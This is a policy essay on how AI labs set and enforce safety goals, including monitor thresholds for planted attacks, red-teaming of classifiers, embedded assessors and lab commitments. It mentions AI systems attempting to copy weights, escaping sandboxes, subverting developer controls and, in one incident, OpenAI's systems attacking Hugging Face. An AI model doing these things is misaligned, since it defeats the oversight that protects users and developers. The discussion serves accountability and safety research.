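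Whole agencies also seem to do worse when their goals are ambiguous. In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) used a 2000 survey of federal employees to rate agencies on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality, then compared the ratings with their own measures of goal ambiguity. Agencies with more leeway in how to carry out their missions, or in how to judge progress, did worse on all four. Having many competing priorities was clearly linked only to lower managerial effectiveness.

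These ratings are employees' opinions, which is a serious weakness. Staff may feel unproductive because nobody has told them what counts as productive. Chun and Rainey took their main measures of ambiguity from official documents, not from the same survey, so the link they found isn't just the result of unhappy employees complaining about everything. But unclear goals could still be linked only to low morale, and not to the quality of the work.

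Jung (2014), in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, used the Program Assessment Rating Tool instead of opinion surveys. The White House budget office scored federal programs with this tool under President George W. Bush. Programs with vaguer targets, timelines and evaluation measures got lower scores. Jung's 2009 dissertation applied the same three measures to 767 programs. The average program had no concrete target for 31% of its objectives. A program one standard deviation vaguer, with no target for about 64%, scored 0.30 standard deviations lower overall, after allowing for differences in size, budget growth and other factors. The link with low scores was weaker for measuring output (say, inspections carried out) instead of outcomes (injuries avoided), at 0.12, and for confusing annual objectives with long-term ones, at 0.08.

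However, the rating tool rewarded clarity directly, since its questions included whether a program's purpose was clear and whether it had a limited number of specific annual measures. Jung responded that vague targets correlated only weakly (−0.12) with scores in the section on purpose and more strongly (−0.40) with scores in the section on results, which made up half of the total.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the results section covered "results that programs can report with accuracy and consistency". A program without targets has little to report in that form, however much good it does. Jung also measured how often programs at 97 agencies achieved their own goals, and agencies with vaguer goals again did worse. But an evaluator will struggle to count a vague goal as achieved, and an agency can raise its success rate by choosing easy goals.

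The experiments are therefore better evidence than the federal data that precision improves performance, at least where somebody can count the output. The federal data show more convincingly that evaluators give vague programs less credit, which also matters to a lab that wants the public to believe in its safety work.

### The case for leaving room

*Goals gone wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) compares goal setting to a strong drug that managers hand out without a prescription. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Lee Iacocca, a senior Ford executive, wanted a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" on sale by 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the fuel tank was prone to catch fire in a crash. Ford met its targets for weight, price and speed to market, but it had set none for safety.

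Experiments have produced the same narrowing on a smaller scale. Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph supposedly meant for a business school's brochure. It contained both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both than students given a specific goal of fixing one or the other.

Ford could have added a safety target alongside its launch date, but such a target may not help much if the launch date is easier to measure. Ordóñez and colleagues do advise managers to make their goals cover everything critical. However, they also describe an experiment in which people choosing stocks had difficult goals for both quantity and quality, and sacrificed quality.

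Precise targets can also hurt performance on complicated, unfamiliar work. In several experiments, people facing a complex task did worse with a specific, difficult goal than when told to "do your best", apparently because they concentrated on the target and tried fewer methods. In a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning the job. Locke and Latham accept this and recommend "learning goals" for complex tasks. For example, a lab could ask a team to find five new ways for an agent to get around its monitor, rather than to get the monitor's miss rate below 5%. This objection matters more for a lab than the Pinto case, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and much of the work is finding out.

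According to Ordóñez and colleagues, people with specific, hard goals also choose riskier strategies and gambles. One of the ten questions they want managers to ask before setting a goal is how it might affect risk-taking, and they advise stating what level of risk is acceptable. A lab that has published its risk tolerance has already done this.

Locke and Latham replied by accusing their critics of bad scholarship. They have a point about the corporate cases, which include Enron and a Sears repair business whose staff overcharged customers to meet a sales quota. These cases were chosen because they ended badly, and nobody counted the companies that set hard targets and did fine. The critics' stronger argument is that most of the research supporting goal-setting used simple tasks with a well-defined score, such as anagrams completed or electricity used. Both sides could easily be right about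 the tasks they studied.

Another argument for leaving some things to judgement is that circumstances change. The Swedish company Facit grew large selling mechanical calculators, and its top managers concentrated on improving them. They declined to make electronic calculators that a subsidiary had designed. When customers switched to electronic ones in the early 1970s, Facit nearly collapsed and became part of Electrolux. A lab that had tied all its thresholds to pretraining a few years ago would have made a similar mistake, because much later progress came from reinforcement learning. Wilson (1989) thought that government reformers constantly made this mistake, fixing one weakness with new rules that then made it impossible to adapt.

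A vague mandate can also hold a coalition together, as SSI's does for its researchers and investors. Founders who insisted on an agreed definition of "safe" before hiring anyone might never have started a company. But this benefit lasts only until the first expensive decision, when people who disagree about the mandate will find out. A lab can therefore tolerate a vague mandate, but the goals under it still need to be specific.

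The little evidence available suggests that broad missions inspire people less than a list of targets does, though one might expect the opposite. In *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, Jung and Rainey (2011) found that employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals were less inclined to say that their duty as public employees motivated them to do a good job. That result depends on a single survey question, so it isn't persuasive by itself.

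Some economic theory also counts against vagueness. In *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole model officials who work hard partly to build a reputation. If outsiders know that an agency is trying to clean up the air, they will think better of its officials when the air gets cleaner, which gives the officials a reason to try. If outsiders can't tell which of several missions the officials are pursuing, a change in air quality is weaker evidence of how able they are, so working hard does less for their reputation. In the model, multiple missions weaken incentives, and "fuzzy" missions, where outsiders are unsure which one the agency is pursuing, weaken them further.

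Anthropic's five pillars create this problem, because the company can offset a bad year for technical safety with good news about medicine. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, similarly warns that central banks that take on climate change may become less accountable as their missions grow. The 1999 model also implies that agencies with several missions should get less autonomy. If that applies to labs, a lab that claims to pursue more goals for humanity should have less discretion in judging whether it has met them.

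### When a reward pulls effort the wrong way

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains when a measurable target does more harm than good. Its example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Standardized tests measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher whose pay depends on the scores will spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else. Making the test more accurate doesn't solve this, because it would still leave out curiosity and creative thinking.

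Suppose an employee has two tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring. If pay is what decides how the employee spends the day, both tasks will get done only if an extra hour pays the same on each:

reward for task A = reward for task B = cost to the employee of one more hour

If nobody can measure task B, the employer can't reward it. Rewarding task A alone would lead the employee to drop task B, so the employer does best to pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so employees on a fixed salary will still do a certain amount of work and divide it however the employer asks.

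To see what is at stake, take a safety team with ten units of effort. It can spend them closing known security holes, which the lab can count, or looking for dangers that nobody has thought of, which it can't. Let the value of the team's work be

value = √(measured effort) + √(unmeasured effort)

Because value grows with the square root of effort, the first few units of effort on either task add the most. An even split yields √5 + √5 = 4.47. If the lab then pays a bonus for each hole closed and nothing for the search, all ten units go to closing holes. The team closes a record number and earns its bonus, but the total value of its work falls by 29%, to √10 + √0 = 3.16.

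The bonus may make people work harder, but it has to double the team's total effort before the lab breaks even. A team on a fixed salary that put in only five units, split evenly, would yield √2.5 + √2.5, which is also 3.16.

A weaker incentive does much less damage. If the team shifts to eight units on security holes and two on the search, the value is 4.24, only 5% below the best possible. A target that staff report on but that doesn't affect their pay is therefore probably worth having. The danger is greater if the unmeasured work is indispensable. In one version of their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the whole job is worthless if the employee neglects the unmeasured part. We can represent this by multiplying the two square roots instead of adding them, and the value then falls from 5 to 0 if the team stops searching. The safety of a superintelligence is likely to be closer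 to this version, since closing every known security hole won't help much if the danger comes from somewhere else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this version to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom penalize late completion, even though delays are common and miserable. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract, and a builder racing a deadline would skimp on them. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check the quality, and they do set deadlines. A lab with a launch date has the homeowner's problem until it can measure safety almost as well as it can measure delay.

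Better measurement is one way out. Another is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to somebody else, with a single person responsible for each task. The engineer who closes security holes can then have a target and a bonus, while the researcher who looks for unknown dangers has a salary and plenty of time. (If two tasks help each other, the lab can safely reward the measurable one. An engineer who reads transcripts to score a monitor may notice a new danger while doing it.)

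An employer can also reduce the rewards for competing work, or forbid it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. Lab employees often own stock, which already rewards commercial success, so dropping all the safety targets would still leave them with a financial reason to favor commercial work. A lab that applied their model would keep its safety researchers off product work and pay them less in stock. Many of those researchers presumably care about safety for its own sake, which weakens the argument, but money matters to them too.

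### Matching the control to the work

A lab can choose between rules and judgment separately for each kind of safety work. Wilson divided government agencies into four types, according to whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. The last column applies his types to a lab.

| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | Government example | Main control for a lab |
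|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Mailing pension checks | Targets |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Procedures |
| Craft | No | Yes | Detectives | Professional judgment |
| Coping | No | No | Police on patrol | Close supervision |

A fair amount of a lab's work is production work, such as fixing known security holes, answering alerts, and running the scheduled tests before a model goes into internal use. Managers can count all of this, and although people find ways to game even simple targets, an employee can't easily do well on the count while failing at the job. The experiments on goal setting apply best to this kind of work, so a lab should set specific, demanding numerical targets for it and publish them.

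Containing a model during training is procedural work. A manager can verify that a training run had no internet access and that two people approved every exception, but if nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the precautions were the reason. The lab should therefore fix the steps in advance and avoid a target of zero incidents, because such a target mostly discourages people from reporting incidents. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) distinguishes procedures that help employees master their tasks from procedures that managers use to coerce effort and compliance. A checklist that shows a tired engineer how to cut off a server at night is helpful, while a form that needs three signatures from people who won't read it probably isn't.

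Red-teaming, in which experts attack a lab's own safeguards, is closer to craft. A manager can't tell by watching an expert whether the work is progressing, but can see whether an attack succeeded, so the lab can fix the question and the deadline and leave the method to the expert. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole found that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission and that specialization strengthens officials' incentives, which favors trusting specialists with this sort of work. However, AI safety is not yet a profession in the way civil engineering is, since it has no licensing exam and no professional body that can stop a careless practitioner from working. A lab should therefore expect less from professional judgment than a bridge builder would.

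Coping work includes some of a lab's most important decisions, such as whether a strange episode reveals misaligned goals or only a badly configured test. Managers can read the conclusion but can't see all the thinking behind it, and they may not learn for years whether it was right. A target would be useless here, and a procedure can only ensure that someone considered the question. The remaining option is to have other people review individual decisions while there is still time to change them. For instance, a second reviewer could examine the same evidence before hearing the first one's conclusion, and a senior researcher could read the full transcript instead of a summary. Such review is slow and expensive, so a lab should save it for serious incidents, the largest training runs and major releases.

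The same work can change type when managers' view of it changes. Wilson's peacetime army is procedural because its commanders can watch soldiers train but can't see whether the training would win a war. Once a war starts, commanders can see who is winning but can't watch every soldier, so the army becomes a craft organization. A lab changes in a similar way when a model gets out of its sandbox. Engineers then need freedom to improvise, so the lab should decide beforehand who will be in charge and what they may shut down, but not prescribe every step of the response.

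A lab can often use a rule and a standard together, as Montana now does by setting a maximum speed and also requiring drivers to slow down in bad conditions. A lab could likewise pause an agent automatically whenever its monitor misses more than 5% of planted attacks, and also let the safety team pause it for any other reason, such as a 4% miss rate where every missed attack was an attempt to copy the weights. Nobody would be allowed to keep the agent running above 5%, even if the misses looked trivial. This would sometimes stop a harmless agent for a few days, but that is a much less serious mistake than letting a dangerous one continue.

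## Writing goals that can be failed

A lab that promises to pause any agent whose monitor misses more than 5% of planted attacks can break that promise, and outsiders can catch it doing so. Labs can't break most of what they publish about safety, usually because they have left out part of the goal. A complete goal has seven parts:

1. Outcome: what should be true if the lab succeeds.
2. Measure: the observation that settles whether it is true.
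3. Baseline: what the measure showed when the lab set the goal.
4. Date: when somebody will check.
5. Owner: one person with authority over whatever the goal needs.
6. Exceptions: the circumstances, listed in advance, that excuse a miss.
7. Consequence: what the lab will do, or stop doing, after a miss.

The outcome, measure and baseline let an outsider tell whether the lab met the goal. The date, owner and consequence cover the rest of the four-part test. Drafters tend to leave out exceptions because they look like loopholes, but a lab that lists none will make them up when it is about to miss the goal.

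### Rewriting a clause

Google DeepMind used to promise that it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. In the next version of its safety framework, it wrote only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) compares the two versions. DeepMind would comply with the new wording whether or not it ever updated a safety case.

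Changing "may" to "will" wouldn't be enough, because DeepMind would still have to act only if somebody there deemed it necessary. The clause also includes no outcome beyond an updated document. Its purpose is presumably to keep a model's safeguards working after release, as attackers learn to get around them. A goal covering every danger would soon be vague again, so the goal here covers only biological weapons.

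DeepMind's older version had the beginnings of a measure, since it listed what the monitoring would draw on, including misuse incidents and continued testing. Suppose an outside team that fully understands the safeguards tries to get usable answers to 100 dangerous requests every quarter. On release day it succeeds with 4, which is the baseline. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The limit has to be somewhat above 4, or the model would often exceed it by bad luck alone. If each of the 100 requests has an independent 4% chance of getting past the safeguards, a limit of 8 gives a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. But if that chance doubled to 8%, the model would still pass 59% of the time. With 400 requests, a baseline of 16 and a limit of 25, false alarms fall to about 1%, and the test misses a doubling only about 11% of the time. The lab should do this calculation before it publishes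 the goal, so that it doesn't commit to a test that would usually miss a doubling.

The owner should be the executive who can restrict the model, not a safety lead who can only ask. One exception seems fair, for an outside team that can't finish on time. A product launch shouldn't be another. The whole clause might then read:

> Each quarter, an outside team with four weeks and full knowledge of the safeguards will try to get usable answers to 400 new requests for help with biological weapons. At release, the team succeeded with 16. We will publish each result within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If the team succeeds with more than 25, the head of product, named below, will limit biology questions to vetted users within seven days. The limit will stay until the team succeeds with 25 or fewer in a new test. One test a year may run up to 30 days late if the outside team can't finish it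 on time.

This version is much longer than the original and covers much less, and DeepMind would need a similar clause for each of the other dangers it tracks. DeepMind could also meet this goal while the model became dangerous in some way that the 400 requests didn't cover, so it should keep the right to act on other evidence. But a journalist could report that DeepMind had missed this goal, which wasn't possible with the original.

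### What twelve frameworks promise

DeepMind's wording is fairly typical. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

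A lab that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that many low scores come from choices about what to promise rather than the limits of the science. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five the study treats as leading in capabilities. A company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold can easily promise a great deal about what it will do on reaching one. So a lab could write commitments that score 54%, but it is less clear that a leading lab could keep them all.

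All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies specify a severity but no probability. None of the twelve explains how it arrived at its tolerance or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them.

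Most of the companies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Lawyers have a good reason to prefer the second version, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A lab with a firm limit can still pause earlier, so "may" adds only the freedom not to pause, although the usual defense of the word is that it leaves room for the unexpected.

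The study scores companies' written policies and doesn't check whether they follow them. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a lab normally reports them. A careful lab that writes little down will score worse than a careless lab with a well-written policy. The criteria also mostly cover whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well with a capability threshold that is much too high. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which lab is safest, but a reasonable guide to how much an outsider could hold each lab to.

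### OpenAI's 20%

A number doesn't help much if nobody has defined what it counts. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years and promised the work a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The number and date made the pledge look much firmer than "safe superintelligence".

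OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of alignment, which it expected many teams to work on. The new team might therefore get all of that compute or only part of it.

The timing was even less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, the team's first-year share could have been 200, 50 or 10 chips.

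In practice it seems to have received very little. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The blog post *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a later *New Yorker* investigation in which four people put the real figure at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

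Yet under the slowest reading of the pledge, the team would have received about 1% to 2% at first. (The comparison is rough because the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it had later.) On that reading, OpenAI wasn't behind schedule when it disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after the announcement and just after Sutskever and Leike had left.

The pledge also lacked a proper owner, because it named Sutskever and Leike, who were supposed to receive the computing power, but not the executives who had to provide it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. A safety budget shouldn't depend on whether executives get along, but most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence. One said it had been there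 from the start.

OpenAI defined success better. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it had been solved. That at least let outsiders judge success, although this community has no defined membership and no established way to decide whether it is convinced.

The number was useful despite its faults. If OpenAI had promised "substantial resources", nobody could have shown that the team got less, and Kahn would have had no story. OpenAI could have fixed most of the faults by adding a sentence such as "From October 2023, the team will have 5% of the chips we own today, and the chief technology officer will publish its share every quarter."

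OpenAI gave a different 20% figure in August 2026, when it said that its new safety monitoring added about that much computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is an estimate of the computing used for monitoring, so it doesn't fulfill a promise to fund research.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it recast some of its earlier promises as recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced a set of safety goals that it aims, but does not promise, to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists these goals, began with eight. By October 19, Anthropic had closed five.

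| Goal | Original deadline | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research | April 1, 2026 | Completed, after one change of date |
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed, not renewed |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Completed, two new goals added |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Completed early |
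| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, expanded |

The red-teaming goal is the best of the eight. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding ways past the classifiers that block questions about weapons. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all of these people together, and had only "moderate confidence" of getting one. It built an automated system and tested it on 8 bounty questions against 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early, so it removed it.

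That result is impressive, but it isn't quite what Anthropic set out to achieve. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used only the biological classifiers. Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't show that the system beat everything hundreds of people found, since they may have found several weaknesses where it found one. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the old wording, shows that success was always going to be judged by the company's own report on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Outsiders can't check the published score until Anthropic releases more detail, which it plans to do.

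The security research went less smoothly. Anthropic met its first goal, which was to choose and begin one to three projects, by April 2. One project was a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. Anthropic set May 15 as the deadline for listing the necessary components and estimating costs and timelines. Ten days before that, it moved the deadline to September 30. It explained that the staff could do more good by speeding up its ordinary security improvements, and that early discussions had left it doubtful that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. (A typing error then left September 15 in the main text until late July.)

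Those are sensible reasons, and Anthropic published them before the deadline passed. Its policy allows it to change goals, but it promises to avoid making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic did that here, because a company that has fallen behind on a project can nearly always find something more urgent to do.

In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototypes and listed the necessary controls, but had done little about physical security because it prioritized other work. The second project was to develop a way to prove that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly swap in a tampered model. Anthropic considers this project both "broadly achieved" and achieved "in full", which are hard to reconcile.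 It built a working prototype and renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it now thinks there are several ways to get enough assurance and the old name was too narrow.

The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps customers' conversations. Anthropic guarantees some customers that it keeps nothing, which makes misuse harder to detect. It promised an internal report by April 1 and finished it on March 29. It had also promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, explaining that it was already starting a major project on data retention for some future models and that other internal processes would keep that project moving.

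Anthropic could hardly have failed this goal. Outsiders can't read the report, and Anthropic would have kept its promise whether or not it decided to set a new goal. Anthropic made a firmer promise in the summary at the top of the original goal, where it said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the analysis. It met the goal as described in the details below the summary, but not as described in the summary itself.

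Proposals for policymakers are much easier to check, because anybody can read them. Anthropic recorded this goal as met on July 8, a week after the deadline, based on its Advanced AI Framework. The goal required the proposals to be "ambitious", which is a matter of opinion.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal, the one that mattered most for a safety mandate. Under that goal, it had promised to maintain a current version of Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It had also promised to check a representative sample of training data against the constitution and to test its own alignment assessments thoroughly, probably by trying them on models it had deliberately misaligned. The deadline was October 1, and on October 19 Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution current and run the tests, "though not as extensively as we had intended".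 It said it had stopped routinely checking the training data because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and that it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals work best for alignment.

Dropping a check that never finds anything new is reasonable if the check works, but a check that couldn't recognize bad data would also find nothing. This one looked only for egregious problems that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic could test the check by planting a hundred bad examples in the sample and counting how many it caught. For now, the only alignment goal left on the Roadmap is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, which a lab could do every time even if its models ignored the document.

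All eight goals had dates, so they pass the first part of the four-part test. The test also requires that an outsider can tell whether Anthropic met each goal. The policy proposals pass this part, red-teaming comes close, and data retention and most of the alignment goal fail. The public Roadmap lists no owner for any goal, although a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy as a whole. It also sets no consequence for missing a goal. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company says only that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

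One of the newer goals has the same flaw as the data-retention goal. It commits Anthropic to publishing, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal for targeting the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Anthropic can miss this goal only by publishing neither.

### Whether it matters who does the grading

Anthropic's main argument for publishing these goals is that it helps its own staff work together on them. Many of the goals need several departments with different bosses and priorities to cooperate, and a public goal acts as a "forcing function" that gets everyone to make time for it. Anthropic believes its policy worked this way when it led the company to build its current protections against biological and chemical weapons. This is plausible, and it fits the trials in which goals worked better when people set them publicly. The red-teaming result is some further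 evidence, though nobody knows how quickly Anthropic would have built the system without a public deadline.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, like the Roadmap on the whole because its concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. But they object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so that it is "grading its own homework". Anthropic's grades so far support this objection. It lists four of the five closed goals as completed or fulfilled, one as retired and none as missed, even though it admits in its own updates that it did less than it had planned on two of the five.

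But Anthropic also published those admissions and archived the old wording, so anyone can grade the goals again. Judged by the original wording, it probably met the red-teaming goal for biological weapons but didn't show that it had met it for chemical ones. It missed the May 15 deadline for the security mock-up and finished most of the work due by the later deadline. It also missed part of the alignment goal. This is a respectable record for eight months' work, but it is less convincing because Anthropic didn't use the word "missed" itself.

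A public goal can also stop being useful for coordination while it is still needed for accountability. Anthropic saw no need for another public goal on data retention because it had other ways to keep its staff moving. That makes sense if the goal is meant to coordinate employees, but it leaves outsiders with no date by which to expect anything. A lab that publishes goals mainly to manage itself will stop publishing them once it can manage without them, even though the public may still want to know how the work is going.

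Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Such a commitment would suit research with uncertain results, since a lab controls how many people it assigns to a problem but not whether they solve it. Given what happened with Superalignment, Anthropic should also state how it will count those people, from what date, and which executive has to provide them.

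## Giving someone the power to check and enforce

If a lab names an executive who has to provide researchers for a safety goal and the researchers never arrive, somebody else has to find out and be able to do something about it. The political scientist Mark Bovens similarly described accountability as requiring that other people be able to observe what an organization does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough.

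Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied these conditions to several kinds of AI oversight and rated American regulation of AI medical devices "strong". The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device reaches patients, its advisory committees discuss devices in public, and it can order a recall. Most of the people who might check an AI lab have much less power than that:

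| Who | What they can see | What they can compel | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Almost everything | Whatever the chief executive will support | The lab |
| Board | What executives and staff bring to it | A halt to a release, or a new chief executive | The lab or its parent |
| Staff who report a breach | Their own work and their colleagues' | Nothing, though they can start an investigation | The lab |
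| Embedded assessor | What the lab agrees to show | Nothing, though they can usually publish | Donors, the lab or both |
| Auditor | The records its contract covers | Nothing, though it can refuse to sign | Usually the lab |
| Regulator | Required reports, and in Europe the model itself | Fines, and in Europe limits on a model | Taxpayers |
| Court | Whatever evidence the parties obtain | Damages and orders | Taxpayers |

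### Officers, boards and staff

A safety officer sees the most and can act the fastest. But the chief executive usually sets the officer's pay and can replace the officer, and the officer's powers come from a policy that the lab can rewrite. A board can fire the chief executive but relies on them for most of what it knows about the company. One remedy is to give directors another source of information. For example, OpenAI has agreed that one group of outside assessors will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

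Employees usually learn of a breach before directors do. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024 and tells staff that they may report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith from retaliation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It covers what they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate, but not what they tell a journalist or a friend at a research group. A product engineer who happens to discover a breach has to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

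That gap matters because much safety work consists of talking to outsiders. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's systems attacked a website that hosts AI models. One of the two had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal the week before. The three also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

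*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals, but seeing three colleagues lose their jobs can make employees more careful regardless of who was right, and they will probably trust a hotline less. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence against self-policing. At a minimum, a lab should write down which conversations with outside evaluators it allows, so that nobody has to guess.

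### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model. An outsider with only the finished model can't tell whether the lab's monitors cover every place the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor flags something.

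In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on labs to give embedded evaluators employee-like access and committed his company to doing so. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that give labs time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

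The first agreements followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, which have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. They would check whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether hard tests bring such behavior out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.
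- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

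Six people for four months is 24 person-months, about six times what outsiders spent reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. Goodfire's job is somewhat different from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

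Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends. From early December the team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

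Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of confidential material. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that only OpenAI uses. The Safety and Security Committee will receive those results in the unredacted report, but the public won't. This restriction is awkward because the case for embedding assessors depends largely on risks that arise before release.

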